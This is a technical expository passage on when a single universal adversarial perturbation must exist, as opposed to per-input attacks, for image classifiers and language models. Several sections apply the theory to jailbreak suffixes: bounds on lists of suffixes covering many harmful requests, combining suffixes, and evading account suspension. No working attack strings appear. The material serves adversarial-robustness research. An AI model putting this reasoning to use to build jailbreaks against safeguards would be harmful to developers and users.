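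So the inequality that makes Gaussian data vulnerable per input guarantees nothing about a single vector, because the minimum success rate it guarantees for tailored perturbations is also the maximum that a single vector can achieve. This means that ordinary accuracy limits universal attacks. If errors occur on one input in a million, a single vector of length 3 can succeed on at most 4 percent of inputs. Accuracy doesn't limit tailored perturbations in this way, because the flat layer of errors in the earlier example stays within reach of nearly every input however thin it is.

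Randomized smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer, relies on the same Neyman–Pearson argument. Its Gaussian distribution comes from noise that the defender adds, so the limit holds for any input and any network. For real data, the comparison is only as accurate as the assumption that the data are Gaussian.

### Random and lazily trained networks

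In another group of theorems, adversarial examples follow from the random weights a network has at the start of training, with no assumption about how the data are distributed. If f(x) = w·x and w points in a random direction in d dimensions, w is nearly perpendicular to any given x when d is large. The distance from x to the decision boundary, |f(x)|/‖w‖, is then about ‖x‖/√d, or 1/28 of the input's length for d = 784.

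Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* that the same distance, up to logarithmic factors, is enough for many random networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. ReLU is a common rule by which a neuron outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) removed the narrowing requirement for two-layer networks and showed that one step along the gradient, the direction in which the output changes fastest, is enough to find an adversarial example.

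Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended this to any fixed number of layers. They show that the gradient hardly changes within a fairly large ball around x, so the network is nearly linear there and a short step along the gradient flips the sign of the output. But if the number of layers grows fast enough with the input dimension, a random network is almost constant and has no adversarial examples. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) connects the two groups of theorems by deriving vulnerability from an isoperimetric inequality on the set of rotations, applied to the network's random weights instead of the data.

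These theorems prove that for any fixed input x, with high probability over the random weights, some short perturbation fools the network on x. They don't prove that, with high probability, every input is vulnerable under the same weights. That stronger claim is false even for f(x) = w·x. Whatever w is, the input x = w is at distance ‖x‖ from the decision boundary, so no short perturbation fools the network on it.

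Daniely and Schacham use Markov's inequality to extend their result from one input to most inputs. If each fixed input has at most a 0.01 percent chance, over the random weights, of having no small adversarial perturbation, then the expected share of such inputs is also at most 0.01 percent. The share is therefore below 1 percent with a probability of at least 99 percent. This holds for any distribution of inputs, but the perturbation may still differ from input to input.

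*Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Ullah and colleagues, 2022) covers networks whose weights change slightly during training. In lazy training, the network is so wide that each neuron's weights hardly move. For a network with m neurons in its hidden layer, the paper allows each neuron's weights to move by at most C/√m, where C is a constant. The theorem holds for one fixed input and all weights within that range at once, so it covers any weights in the range that training produces, even if the training is designed to resist attacks. A corollary states that, for inputs of length 1, perturbations of length about 1/√d cause errors on at least 90 percent of inputs. The perturbation is again a step along the gradient at the particular input.

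Markov's inequality would deliver a universal perturbation if the perturbation depended only on the weights and not on x. In the networks that Wang and colleagues study, a short calculation finds one. The output is

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ aₛ max(0, wₛ·x),

where the sum runs over the m neurons, each aₛ is +1 or −1, and the wₛ are random Gaussian vectors. Since max(0, t) = t/2 + |t|/2, the output splits into two parts:

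f(x) = u·x + (1/(2√m)) Σ aₛ|wₛ·x|, with u = (1/(2√m)) Σ aₛwₛ.

The vector u is the same for every input and is about √d/2 long. In a wide network, the absolute-value part has almost no slope along u at a typical input, so subtracting a multiple of u lowers the output at nearly the same rate everywhere. The gradient at a typical input is about √(d/2) long. An attacker can therefore turn most positive outputs negative with one fixed vector that is only about 1.4 times as long as the perturbation tailored to the hardest of those inputs. Lazy training changes u by at most C/2, which is negligible in high dimensions.

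Such networks do have a universal perturbation for one-sided attacks, because half of each neuron's response is linear and these linear halves add up to a single vector that acts on all inputs. Per-input vulnerability isn't the reason. The calculation doesn't apply to networks in practical use, which have many layers and move far from their starting weights. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy under attack improved as they let the weights move further.

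### Susceptible to attack, stable under noise and universal at once

In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) try to explain why networks that withstand heavy random noise fail under tiny adversarial perturbations. In their basic model, each of two classes occupies a ball of radius 1, the centres are 2ε apart, and the classifier's flat boundary runs halfway between them. The balls overlap heavily if ε is small. As in the cube theorem, each class's density may exceed the uniform density only by a bounded factor.

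With evenly spread classes, ε = 0.1 and 3,072 dimensions (the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image), the bounds imply that the classifier errs on at most about one input in ten million. At least 98.9 percent of inputs have an adversarial perturbation of length 0.15, while random perturbations of up to that length cause an error less than once in 100,000 tries. For two random inputs from the same class, there is at least a 95 percent probability that every perturbation that pushes one of them more than 0.1 past the boundary also fools the classifier on the other.

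All of this follows from concentration of measure. Nearly every point of a high-dimensional ball lies close to any given hyperplane through its centre, so nearly every member of a class is about ε from the boundary. At that distance, a classifier can be accurate and still be open to attack on nearly every input. Random noise rarely helps an attacker because it is nearly perpendicular to the direction straight towards the boundary. A perturbation that moves one member well past the boundary also works on nearly all the others, because they start on the same side at about the same distance.

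Sutton and colleagues compared adversarial attacks with random noise in trained networks. On pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, about 90 percent of test images were susceptible to an adversarial attack. Only 2.6 percent of the susceptible images were misclassified under any of 2,000 random perturbations tried on each, which were up to five times as long as the adversarial one. With ImageNet photographs and perturbations up to ten times as long, the figures were 2.5 and 1.4 percent for two standard networks. These results support the model's account of susceptibility and noise, but the experiments didn't test whether a perturbation for one image works on another.

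In the model, universality comes from the shape of the boundary. Sutton and colleagues also consider curved boundaries that rise and fall above a flat plane, so that every line at right angles to the plane crosses the boundary exactly once. Moving an input a distance t along such a line toward the boundary either brings it t closer, measured along the line, or carries it across. The same step, if long enough, therefore fools the classifier on nearly the whole class, however uneven the boundary is. The surface of a ball doesn't have this shape, because a line that enters the ball also leaves it.

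## Conditions under which a single perturbation must exist

Per-input vulnerability implies universal vulnerability if the fooling sets of different inputs overlap enough. Four standard results from probability, game theory and geometry give conditions that guarantee this overlap. The results apply to any model that meets their conditions, so the hard part is showing that a trained network does.

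### A random candidate that often works

Suppose an attacker draws a perturbation v at random from some distribution q, without looking at the input, and that for every input x the draw fools the model with probability at least p. Then some single perturbation has a fooling rate of at least p. The proof swaps the order of two averages:

average over v of (fooling rate of v) = average over x of P(v fools x) ≥ p.

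If the candidate perturbations' fooling rates average at least p, at least one candidate must have a fooling rate of at least p. The proof also works if p is only the average, across inputs, of the fraction of candidates that fool each input, so there can be some inputs that no candidate fools.

Suppose an attacker has 20 candidate suffixes and 1,000 requests, and at least one of the suffixes jailbreaks the model on each request. A suffix chosen at random then works on any given request with probability at least 1/20. The average suffix therefore works on at least 50 requests, so some suffix must work on at least 50. If five of the 20 work on each request, some suffix must work on at least 250.

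There are roughly 10⁹⁴ strings of twenty tokens. If these are the candidates and each request is broken by exactly one of them, p is 10⁻⁹⁴, and the argument guarantees only a string that breaks that share of the requests. Any string that breaks a single request breaks a larger share. No general argument can improve on the bound of 1/n for n candidates, because the earlier example with a separate suffix for every request meets it exactly.

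The attacker may choose the distribution q to suit the model, as long as it is the same for every input. Experiments by Sutton and colleagues showed that random noise is a poor choice for image classifiers. A better choice is a set of perturbations that each already work on some input. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) optimised 1,200 suffixes against a small language model, each for one harmful request. Most broke more than 2 percent of 741 requests, so the average across all the suffixes was more than 1 percent, and the averaging argument guarantees that at least one suffix matches or exceeds that average. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues prove one of their theorems on image classifiers by drawing perturbations at random from a subspace that contains most of each normal vector to the decision boundary.

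### Candidates that almost always work

A stronger premise gives strict universality. Suppose there are N inputs and, for each one, fewer than 1/N of the candidate perturbations fail to fool the model. By the union bound, the share of candidates that fail on at least one input is less than N × 1/N = 1, so at least one candidate fools the model on all N inputs.

For the union bound to guarantee a single perturbation that works on all of 1,000 requests, more than 99.9 percent of the candidates would have to work on any given request. If 5 percent of candidates fail on each request, the bound covers at most 19 requests. Averaging still guarantees a candidate that works on at least 95 percent of requests, however many there are.

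The union bound also proves Adleman's theorem, which is about algorithms that flip coins. Leonard Adleman proved a version in 1978 for algorithms that can err on only one of the two answers to a yes-or-no question, and Charles Bennett and John Gill extended it to algorithms that can err on both. Suppose the algorithm errs with probability at most one third on every input. Running it 48n times on an input of n bits and taking a majority vote cuts the error probability to at most e⁻ⁿ. There are 2ⁿ inputs of that length, so the probability that a random sequence of coin flips fails on any of them is at most (2/e)ⁿ, which is below 1. The fact that most sequences work for each input therefore implies that some fixed sequence works for every input of length n.

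The main step in this proof is the majority vote, which raises a modest success rate enough for the union bound to work. An attacker on a chatbot would need a similar way to combine candidates. Suppose a random suffix breaks each request with probability 0.2, and suppose that a prompt containing several suffixes succeeds whenever any of them would have succeeded alone. With 31 independent suffixes, the failure probability on a given request is 0.8³¹, just under one in 1,000, so for any set of 1,000 requests, some single prompt of 31 suffixes would break them all. But suffixes may interfere with one another, and per-input vulnerability doesn't rule that out. Image perturbations are even harder to combine, since their sum may exceed the size limit and their effects may cancel.

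### Random perturbations and the minimax theorem

The averaging argument starts from a random perturbation that fools every input with some probability. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 gives the exact condition under which one exists. Let A(x, q) be the probability that a perturbation drawn from q fools the model on x, and let A(μ, v) be the fooling rate of v on inputs drawn from μ. If there are finitely many inputs and perturbations, as there are for digital images and for texts of limited length, then

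max over q of minₓ A(x, q) = min over μ of maxᵥ A(μ, v).

Some random perturbation fools each input with probability at least c if and only if, for every distribution over inputs, some single perturbation has a fooling rate of at least c.

Averaging proves one direction. For the other, each perturbation can be written as a list of zeros and ones, with one entry per input and a 1 where it fools the model. Choosing a perturbation at random gives a weighted average of these lists, in which each entry is the probability of fooling that input. These averages form a convex set. If no average lies in the region where every entry is at least c, a flat surface separates the set from that region. The direction perpendicular to the surface gives each input a nonnegative weight. Scaled to add up to 1, these weights form a distribution over inputs on which every perturbation has a fooling rate below c.

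In a two-class linear classifier, the highest success rate that a random perturbation can guarantee on each input equals the best rate that a single vector can achieve on the hardest distribution of inputs. Suppose every input is close enough to the decision boundary for an allowed perturbation to cross it. An attacker can then flip a coin to decide whether to add or subtract the same long step along the boundary's normal, which fools the classifier on each input with probability at least one half. No random perturbation can guarantee more, because when half the inputs lie on each side of the boundary, any single vector fails to fool the classifier on at least half of them.

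The theorem also lets us rule out such random attacks by finding a single input distribution on which every perturbation does badly. In the earlier example with a ball of errors in the middle of Gaussian data, no vector moves more than 1 percent of inputs into the ball, so no random choice of vector can give every input more than a 1 percent chance of landing there.

Success on a single benchmark is much weaker than the theorem's condition, which must hold for every distribution over inputs. A suffix that works on 80 percent of a benchmark's requests may fail on all the requests about weapons. If every other suffix also fails on those requests, c is zero, because one possible distribution contains only weapons requests.

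### Convex fooling sets

The remaining condition concerns the shape of the fooling sets rather than their size. *Helly-type Problems* (Bárány and Kalai, 2021) states Helly's theorem for finitely many convex sets in d dimensions. Whenever each group of d + 1 sets shares at least one point, some single point lies in every set. So if the fooling sets are convex and every group of d + 1 inputs has a perturbation that fools the model on the whole group, one perturbation fools the model on every input.

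In one dimension the sets are intervals, and the theorem requires every two of them to overlap. No interval can then begin after another has ended, so the point where the last one begins lies in all of them. In d dimensions, take d + 2 sets and suppose that any d + 1 of them share a point. For each set, pick a point that lies in all the others. By Radon's theorem, these d + 2 points can be split into two groups whose convex hulls share a point z, where the convex hull of a group is the smallest convex set that contains it. Each set contains all the picked points except possibly the one picked for it, so it contains every point in the group without that one. Because the set is convex, it also contains that group's hull, and therefore z. So z lies in all d + 2 sets, and induction extends the result to any larger number of sets.

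Fooling sets are sometimes convex. In a one-sided attack, a perturbation v fools the model on x when x + v lies in the error region. The fooling set of x is the error region shifted by −x, so it is convex whenever the error region is. Limiting the length of v keeps it convex. But if any change of label counts as a success, the error region is everything outside the region of the original label, which is usually not convex even for a linear classifier.

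The earlier example, in which the error region is a ball in the middle of the data and therefore convex, shows how much the size of the groups matters. For inputs at the typical distance of 28 from the centre, all exactly perpendicular to one another, a vector of length 1.6 moves one input into the ball. A single vector needs a length of about 2.3 to move two inputs into the ball, 3.0 for three and 3.6 for four. If the length is limited to 3, every three such inputs share a perturbation, but no four do. Without a limit, at most nine can share one. To guarantee a single perturbation for all inputs, Helly's theorem would require a shared perturbation for every group of 785, one more than the number of pixels.

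The theorem is therefore useful only when the perturbations lie in a space with few dimensions. If the attacker may combine only ten fixed patterns, groups of 11 are enough. But 1,000 inputs contain about 2 × 10²⁵ groups of 11, so nobody could check them all. A researcher could instead sample groups and estimate the share α that have a common perturbation. The fractional version of Helly's theorem, in the sharp form that Bárány and Kalai give, then guarantees a single perturbation that works on at least a share

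β = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/(d+1))

of the inputs. With d = 1 and α = 99 percent, β is 90 percent. With d = 10 it falls to 34 percent, and with d = 784 to 0.6 percent. To guarantee success on half of the inputs when d = 10, α would have to be at least 99.95 percent.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, measured how often a single perturbation can fool every image in a small group. They divided 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images into random groups and searched for one perturbation per group. Their method gives more weight to images not yet fooled, much as the opponent in the minimax theorem can choose the hardest distribution. On the VGG16 network, it fooled both images in 86 percent of pairs, all five in 63 percent of groups of five, and all ten in 31 percent of groups of ten. On GoogLeNet, the corresponding figures were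 78, 34 and 2 percent. These figures are lower bounds on how often a shared perturbation exists, since the search may have missed some.

Even for VGG16, the Helly guarantee would be weak. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, so the strict theorem needs groups of 3,073. If the perturbations came from a space of only nine dimensions and the fooling sets were convex, success on 31 percent of groups of ten would guarantee a single perturbation that fools only 3.6 percent of images.

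The same experiment shows that strict universality can be much rarer than a high fooling rate suggests. On groups of ten images, a search that weighted all images equally fooled VGG16 on 86 percent of individual images, but it fooled the network on all ten images in only 22 percent of groups. Shifting weight to the resistant images raised the share of groups fooled completely to 31 percent and lowered the share of individual images fooled to 79 percent.

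Digital images raise a further problem, because pixel values are whole numbers. Bárány and Kalai report that for sets of whole-number points inside convex regions, the required group size rises from d + 1 to 2ᵈ. An attacker who can change ten pixel values would need to check groups of 1,024 instead of 11. A fractional version still works with groups of 11. Convexity has no obvious meaning for text, because no string lies halfway between two others.

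### Why testing inputs one at a time cannot settle the question

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, studies how hard it is in the worst case to decide whether a given network has a universal perturbation. One version of the problem concerns a patch, a set of input positions that an attacker overwrites with fixed values from a finite list. The problem is to decide whether some choice of values makes the network give a chosen answer on every input. This has the form "there is a v such that for every x", and Wurm proves it complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of problem classes in which each level allows one more alternation between "there is" and "for every".

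Ordinary robustness verifiers solve problems one level lower in the polynomial hierarchy, such as whether any perturbation within a limit fools the network on one given input. If some method could always answer the question about patches with a polynomial number of calls to such a verifier, the hierarchy would collapse to just above the verifier's level, which most complexity theorists think doesn't happen. Testing inputs one at a time is logically insufficient to establish a universal attack, and under that assumption, no efficient way of choosing the tests and combining their results works for every network, though particular networks may be easy.

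Wurm also considers the reverse order, per-input vulnerability, under the name "universal vulnerability". This problem also belongs to the second level, on the side where "for every" comes first, but whether it is among the hardest problems there is an open question.

The proof about patches requires values to come from a finite list. Wurm gives a tiny network for which neither 0 nor 1 works as a patch, but ½ does. The network encodes the formula "u or not u", which is true for both permitted values, but neither half is active at ½. A search over continuous values can therefore find a universal patch that no permitted input could contain. Searches that treat a chatbot's tokens as continuous vectors may fail in the same way, since most such vectors don't correspond to any token.

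### Lists, templates and procedures

An attacker may not need one string for everything. The next weaker form of universality is a short list of strings, at least one of which works on each input. If a random candidate fools the model on every input with probability at least p, then k independent candidates all fail on a given input with probability at most (1 − p)ᵏ, which is at most e^(−pk). By the union bound, some list of k candidates covers all N inputs as soon as N·e^(−pk) < 1, that is, when

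k > ln N / p.

For N = 1,000 and p = 0.2, a list of 35 strings is enough, and 70 are enough for a million inputs. Averaging alone guarantees only a single string that works on at least 20 percent of the inputs. The attacker can also build the list step by step. Averaging applies to any subset of the inputs, so some candidate covers at least a fifth of the inputs still uncovered. The attacker adds that candidate to the list and repeats.

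The Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers relies on such a list. It checks a number against trial values, and for any odd composite number, at least three quarters of the possible values show that it is composite. Testing with 2 alone misses some composites, such as 2,047 = 23 × 89. But testing with 2, 7 and 61 catches every odd composite number below 2³², so a computer can test numbers of that size without randomness.

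In game theory, *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory* studies lists of this kind. It uses the term "dovetailing set" for a small set of moves from which a player picks the best after the opponent has committed. It also proves that a player can do nearly as well as the best random strategy by choosing at random from a short list, whose length grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves the opponent has. For 1,000 inputs, a standard bound on random sampling gives a list of 346 perturbations. A random pick from this list fools the model on each input with a probability at most 0.1 below the best achievable.

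Convexity can also produce short lists. Bárány and Kalai quote a 1957 theorem of Hadwiger and Debrunner which implies, for convex sets in the plane, that if some four of every five sets share a point, then two points are enough to meet all the sets. Alon and Kleitman's *Piercing convex sets* settled the general problem. It proves that if some q of every p sets share a point, and q is larger than the dimension, then the number of points needed to meet every set has a bound that doesn't depend on how many sets there are. The proof combines the fractional Helly theorem with linear programming duality, which is closely related to the minimax theorem. The condition on q is necessary because, in the plane, any number of lines can cross in pairs without any three meeting at a point, so a short list of points can't meet them all.

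For someone with unlimited attempts, a list of 35 strings is nearly as useful as a single string. The difference matters to a developer who suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests. A list would also do badly in a test that allows one fixed prompt per model, even if it covered every request.

A template is weaker still, because the final text varies with the request. It consists of a fixed frame and a fixed rule for filling it, such as copying the request in unchanged or translating it first. The averaging, union-bound and minimax arguments all apply to templates, with A(x, t) equal to 1 if template t works when filled with request x. There may be few enough candidate templates for averaging to be informative. If 20 templates together break 1,000 requests, at least one of them breaks 50 or more. The filling rule has to be simple, because if it could be a table listing a separate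 suffix for each request, every collection of tailored attacks would count as a template.

The weakest form is a procedure that takes a request and returns an attack made for it. Per-input vulnerability always implies that one exists, at least in the mathematical sense of a function. Logicians write this as

∀x ∃v R(x, v) if and only if ∃f ∀x R(x, f(x)).

The function f is a Skolem function. The right-hand side begins with "there is", as strict universality does, but it replaces the fixed v with f(x), which may change with x. For text, f(x) can be the shortest string that jailbreaks the model on request x, with ties broken alphabetically. The claim that "one method jailbreaks the model on every request" may therefore mean only that every request has a jailbreak.

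The stronger forms restrict f. A single universal string corresponds to a constant f, and a list of 35 strings corresponds to an f with 35 possible values. Picking an entry from that list takes about 5 bits of information about the request, while specifying an arbitrary string of twenty tokens takes about 312 bits.

Even a computable f may be useless in practice. Trying all 10⁹⁴ strings of twenty tokens would eventually find one that works, but at 10¹⁸ tries per second it could take 10⁷⁶ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. Similarly, when the signature backdoor described earlier is planted in a robust classifier, only the holder of the secret key can calculate f efficiently.

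## The view that the geometry of decision boundaries guarantees universal perturbations

Even if every input lies close to a decision boundary, a single vector can fail to change the network's classification of most inputs, because the boundaries near different inputs may face in unrelated directions. On the geometric view, these boundaries face in similar directions or curve in similar ways in trained networks. If either similarity is strong enough, a universal perturbation provably exists. The view began as an attempt to explain an experimental result.

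### One vector built up image by image

In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built universal perturbations with a loop over 10,000 training images, ten for each ImageNet label. The perturbation v starts as a vector of zeros. For each image, the loop adds v and checks whether the network's label changes. If it doesn't, the DeepFool algorithm searches for the shortest extra step that changes it, and the loop adds that step to v. If v then exceeds the size limit, the loop replaces it with the nearest vector within the limit. The loop keeps passing through the images until v fools the desired share of them. The procedure isn't guaranteed to succeed, because a step that fools one image can undo the effect of v on others.

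It succeeded on all six networks they tried. One version of the limit let each colour value change by at most 10 on a scale from 0 to 255. The other capped the length of v at 2,000, about 4 percent of the length of an average image. The fooling rates on 50,000 new images were:

| Network | Each value changes by at most 10 | Length at most 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 87.0% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 85.6% |
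| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 88.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 82.0% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 90.3% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 84.5% |

With only 500 images, fewer than one per label, the loop produced a vector that fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30 percent of new images. Shuffling the images produced other such vectors, nearly perpendicular to one another.

The network gave most of the perturbed images one of a few "dominant" labels, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspect occupy large regions of the input space. This explains how one vector can change the labels of more than half the images, which is the limit for a linear classifier with two equally common labels. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) describes universal perturbations as a sign of systemic vulnerabilities that an attacker can exploit regardless of the input.

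### Unrelated boundaries would need a much longer vector

To test whether length alone explained these fooling rates, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared several vectors of length 2,000 on CaffeNet. The universal vector fooled the network on 85 percent of images and a random one on 10 percent. A perturbation tailored to one randomly chosen image, scaled up to the same length, did far worse than the universal vector, and so did the sum of many tailored perturbations.

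A simple case shows how long a shared vector has to be when boundaries are unrelated. Take k inputs, each at distance 1 from a flat boundary, and let their unit normals n₁ to nₖ all be perpendicular to one another. A shared vector v crosses every boundary if nᵢ·v ≥ 1 for each i. The sum of the normals does this, and its length is √k by Pythagoras's theorem. No shorter vector can, because

‖v‖² ≥ (n₁·v)² + … + (nₖ·v)² ≥ k.

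So a shared vector must have length 10 for 100 such inputs and length 100 for 10,000, although a tailored perturbation of length 1 is enough for each input.

In d dimensions, at most d normals can be perpendicular to each other, so the length in this example never exceeds √d. Random noise must be about that long to cross a single boundary, because only about 1/√d of a random vector's length points along any given normal. For ImageNet photographs, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues put the required length of random noise at about 20,000, ten times the length of their universal vector. They inferred from this gap that the boundaries near different images are correlated.

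However, the correlation is far from perfect. The universal perturbation looks small to people, but it is long compared with the distance to the nearest boundary. Its length is 4 percent of an image's, which is 13 to 20 times that of the tailored perturbations DeepFool finds, which average 0.2 to 0.3 percent. If the boundaries were flat, a vector that long could cross between 180 and 400 of them, even with their normals all perpendicular to one another.

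To measure the correlation directly, they computed the normal to the decision boundary near each of many images and made the normals the columns of a matrix. The singular values show how many dimensions the columns effectively occupy. A two-class linear classifier has only one nonzero singular value, because all its normals lie along one line. For random columns, the singular values decline slowly. CaffeNet's fell quickly, so most of its normals lie close to a subspace with relatively few dimensions. A random vector of length 2,000 from the span of the top 100 singular vectors fooled the network on 38 percent of new images. This is almost four times the rate for a random vector from the whole space, but less than half the rate for the universal perturbation.

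### Flat boundaries whose normals share a few dimensions

The following year, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem. For simplicity, it places every input at distance 1 from the nearest boundary. It assumes that the normals lie close to a subspace S with m dimensions, so that projecting any unit normal onto S leaves a length of at least 1 − τ. It also assumes that the boundaries are flat enough. If n is the unit normal near x, and v is a vector of length at most ρ with |n·v| ≥ 1, then x + v or x − v must have a different label from x. Under these assumptions, some vector of length at most

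ρ = √(em) / (δ(1 − τ))

is a universal direction with a fooling rate of at least 1 − δ. Here e is the constant 2.718.

The proof uses the averaging argument from the previous section. Draw v at random from the vectors of length ρ in S. Its component along any fixed direction in S has a typical size of ρ/√m and falls below δρ/√(em) with probability at most δ. Projecting the normal onto S leaves at least 1 − τ of its length, so with probability at least 1 − δ,

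|n·v| ≥ (1 − τ) · δρ/√(em) = 1.

For each input, either adding or subtracting a random v therefore fools the classifier with probability at least 1 − δ. So some fixed v, either added or subtracted, must fool it on at least a fraction 1 − δ of inputs.

A linear classifier with L labels satisfies both assumptions. Its decision boundaries are flat, and their normals are differences between L weight vectors, so they lie in a space of at most L − 1 dimensions. With ten labels and a fooling rate of 80 percent, the bound is about 25 times the tailored length. The flatness assumption rules out the earlier example of a thin layer of errors, where all the normals lie along one line but long vectors overshoot the layer.

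Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did not think this theorem could explain their discovery. In deep networks the normals typically occupy more dimensions than there are labels, so the bound is very loose. With m = 1,000 and a fooling rate of 85 percent, the bound allows a vector about 350 times as long as the tailored perturbations, whereas the vectors they had found were 13 to 20 times as long. The theorem also lets the attacker choose for each image whether to add or subtract v, but the 2016 vectors worked with a fixed sign.

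### Boundaries that curve around the input

A curved boundary can produce a universal perturbation even when the normals have nothing in common. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 27 in 784 dimensions, and the label changes at the surface of a ball of radius 28 with the same centre. A tailored perturbation of length 1, pointing straight outwards, moves any input out of the ball. These perturbations point in every possible direction, so a vector that helps one input move outwards pushes the input opposite it inwards. Now add the same vector v, of length 10, to every input:

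‖x + v‖² = 27² + 2x·v + 10² = 829 + 2x·v.

The input leaves the ball if its squared distance from the center exceeds 28² = 784. The term 2x·v in that squared distance averages zero with a standard deviation of about 19, so an input stays inside only if the term is more than 2.3 standard deviations below its average. About 99 percent of the inputs therefore leave the ball, and by symmetry every vector of length 10 moves the same share out. A vector of length 7.4 is enough for about half of them.

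If the inputs instead bunch together on the sphere, a random vector of length 10 still has a 99 percent chance of moving each one out. Vectors of this length therefore fail on an average of 1 percent of the inputs, so some vector moves out at least 99 percent of them, and at most one vector in ten fails on more than 10 percent.

By the same algebra, no single vector is a universal perturbation in the earlier example, where the errors form a ball, because the attacker there has to move inputs into the ball instead of out of it.

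Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call a boundary's curvature positive when it bends around the input, as it does for inputs inside the ball, and negative when it bends away. Their second theorem requires positive curvature only in a shared subspace S with m dimensions. Let r be the tailored perturbation for x, again of length 1. Pick a random direction in S and consider the plane that contains it and r. The theorem assumes that, with probability at least 1 − β, every perturbation u in this plane of length at most ρ changes the label if

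κ‖u − r‖² + r·(u − r) ≥ 0.

This confines the original label, within that distance, to a circle of radius 1/(2κ) in the plane. (The paper describes the radius as 1/κ, but the inequality gives half that.) A larger κ therefore means a more tightly curved boundary. If the assumption holds for nearly every input, there is a universal perturbation with a fooling rate of at least 1 − δ − β and a length of at most

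ρ = κ^(−1/2) + κ^(−1) · √(2 ln(2/δ)/m).

The proof again draws v at random from S and averages. A random v is nearly perpendicular to r, so moving along it brings the input little closer to the nearest point of the boundary, but after a distance of about κ^(−1/2) the input reaches the part of the boundary that has curved round to the side. The other term in the bound allows for vectors that point slightly away from r. In the example with the ball, κ is 1/56, and for a failure rate of 1 percent the bound is 14, while the true value is 10. The theorem assumes nothing about the normals, and its vector works without a choice of sign, unlike the one for flat boundaries.

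The ball is unrealistic in that any vector of length 10, including random noise, moves inputs out of it, whereas image classifiers withstand random noise well. A shared subspace removes this problem. Suppose the label depends on only 50 of the 784 coordinates, and the radii of 27 and 28 are measured in those coordinates alone. A random vector of length 10 within the 50 coordinates then fools the classifier on about 72 percent of inputs. A random vector of the same length in all 784 coordinates fools it on fewer than 1 percent, because only about a quarter of the vector's length lies in the coordinates that matter. A classifier can therefore be robust to random noise and still have many universal perturbations.

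### Curvature in trained networks

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested the curvature assumption on a small network, LeNet, trained on CIFAR-10. For each of 100 training images, they found the nearest point on the decision boundary and computed the Hessian there, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the boundary bends. They averaged these matrices and let S be the span of the directions with the largest average curvature. On 1,000 validation images, the boundary curved positively on average along random directions in S, provided S had few dimensions.

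By the theorem, random vectors from S should be universal perturbations. When S was low-dimensional, they fooled LeNet on nearly 85 percent of validation images, at a fifth of the length at which random noise fools it on most images. The 2016 loop needed at least 2,000 training images to do about as well. Random vectors from a subspace built from normals to the decision boundaries had lower fooling rates, which suggests that the boundaries' curvature matters more than their orientation.

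They also found that the vectors the 2016 loop had produced for CaffeNet and LeNet lay along directions in which the boundary was strongly positively curved, although the loop does not use curvature. Along random directions, the boundary was almost flat. The curved subspaces of LeNet and another network, NiN, nearly shared several directions, which may be why universal perturbations often transfer between networks.

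The experiment confirms the sign of the curvature but not the theorem's formula for length. The κ in the formula is a second derivative divided by the length of the gradient, and the plotted curvature omits that division. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) points out the omission in a comparison of curvature formulas and derives a corrected one. The omission can't change the curvature's sign, because the gradient's length is positive, but it can change which images dominate an average.

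Their own measurements fit less well with the theorem's assumption. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the shortest adversarial perturbation, then for the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on, up to 50 perturbations per image. They measured the boundary's curvature near 50 of these images, and at every boundary point it was positive in some directions and negative in others. In normally trained networks the average curvature tended to be negative, so near natural images the boundary bends away from the image more than around it.

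Paiton and colleagues' result means that positive curvature is not a general feature of boundaries near natural images. It doesn't refute the theorem, which requires positive curvature only in one small subspace that many images share. Paiton and colleagues computed a separate subspace for each image, and they note that the 2017 subspaces were instead chosen to work across images. The argument for universal perturbations therefore depends on finding that shared subspace, and the 2017 paper measured its average curvature on one small network.

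The same data show how large the fooling sets of individual images can be. Perturbations of length at most 0.25 (with pixel values from 0 to 1) reduced the normally trained network's accuracy from 95 percent to 2 percent along the closest direction, and to 10 percent along the tenth perpendicular direction. Larger fooling sets can overlap more, but the experiment didn't measure whether they do.

Adversarial training moved the boundaries further away and made them flatter. Paiton and colleagues take this as support for the 2017 claim that more curvature goes with more vulnerability. Since distance and curvature changed together, the comparison can't separate their effects.

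### One subspace for all inputs, then a vector for each

Between a single vector for all inputs and a free choice for each lies an intermediate form of universality. The attacker fixes a subspace V in advance and then, for each input, picks a vector within V:

∃V ∀x ∃v ∈ V with ‖v‖ ≤ ε: v fools the model on x.

If V is the whole space, this is ordinary per-input vulnerability. If V is a single line, the attacker has a universal direction and can adjust the length for each input. The smaller V is, the closer the attack is to a universal one.

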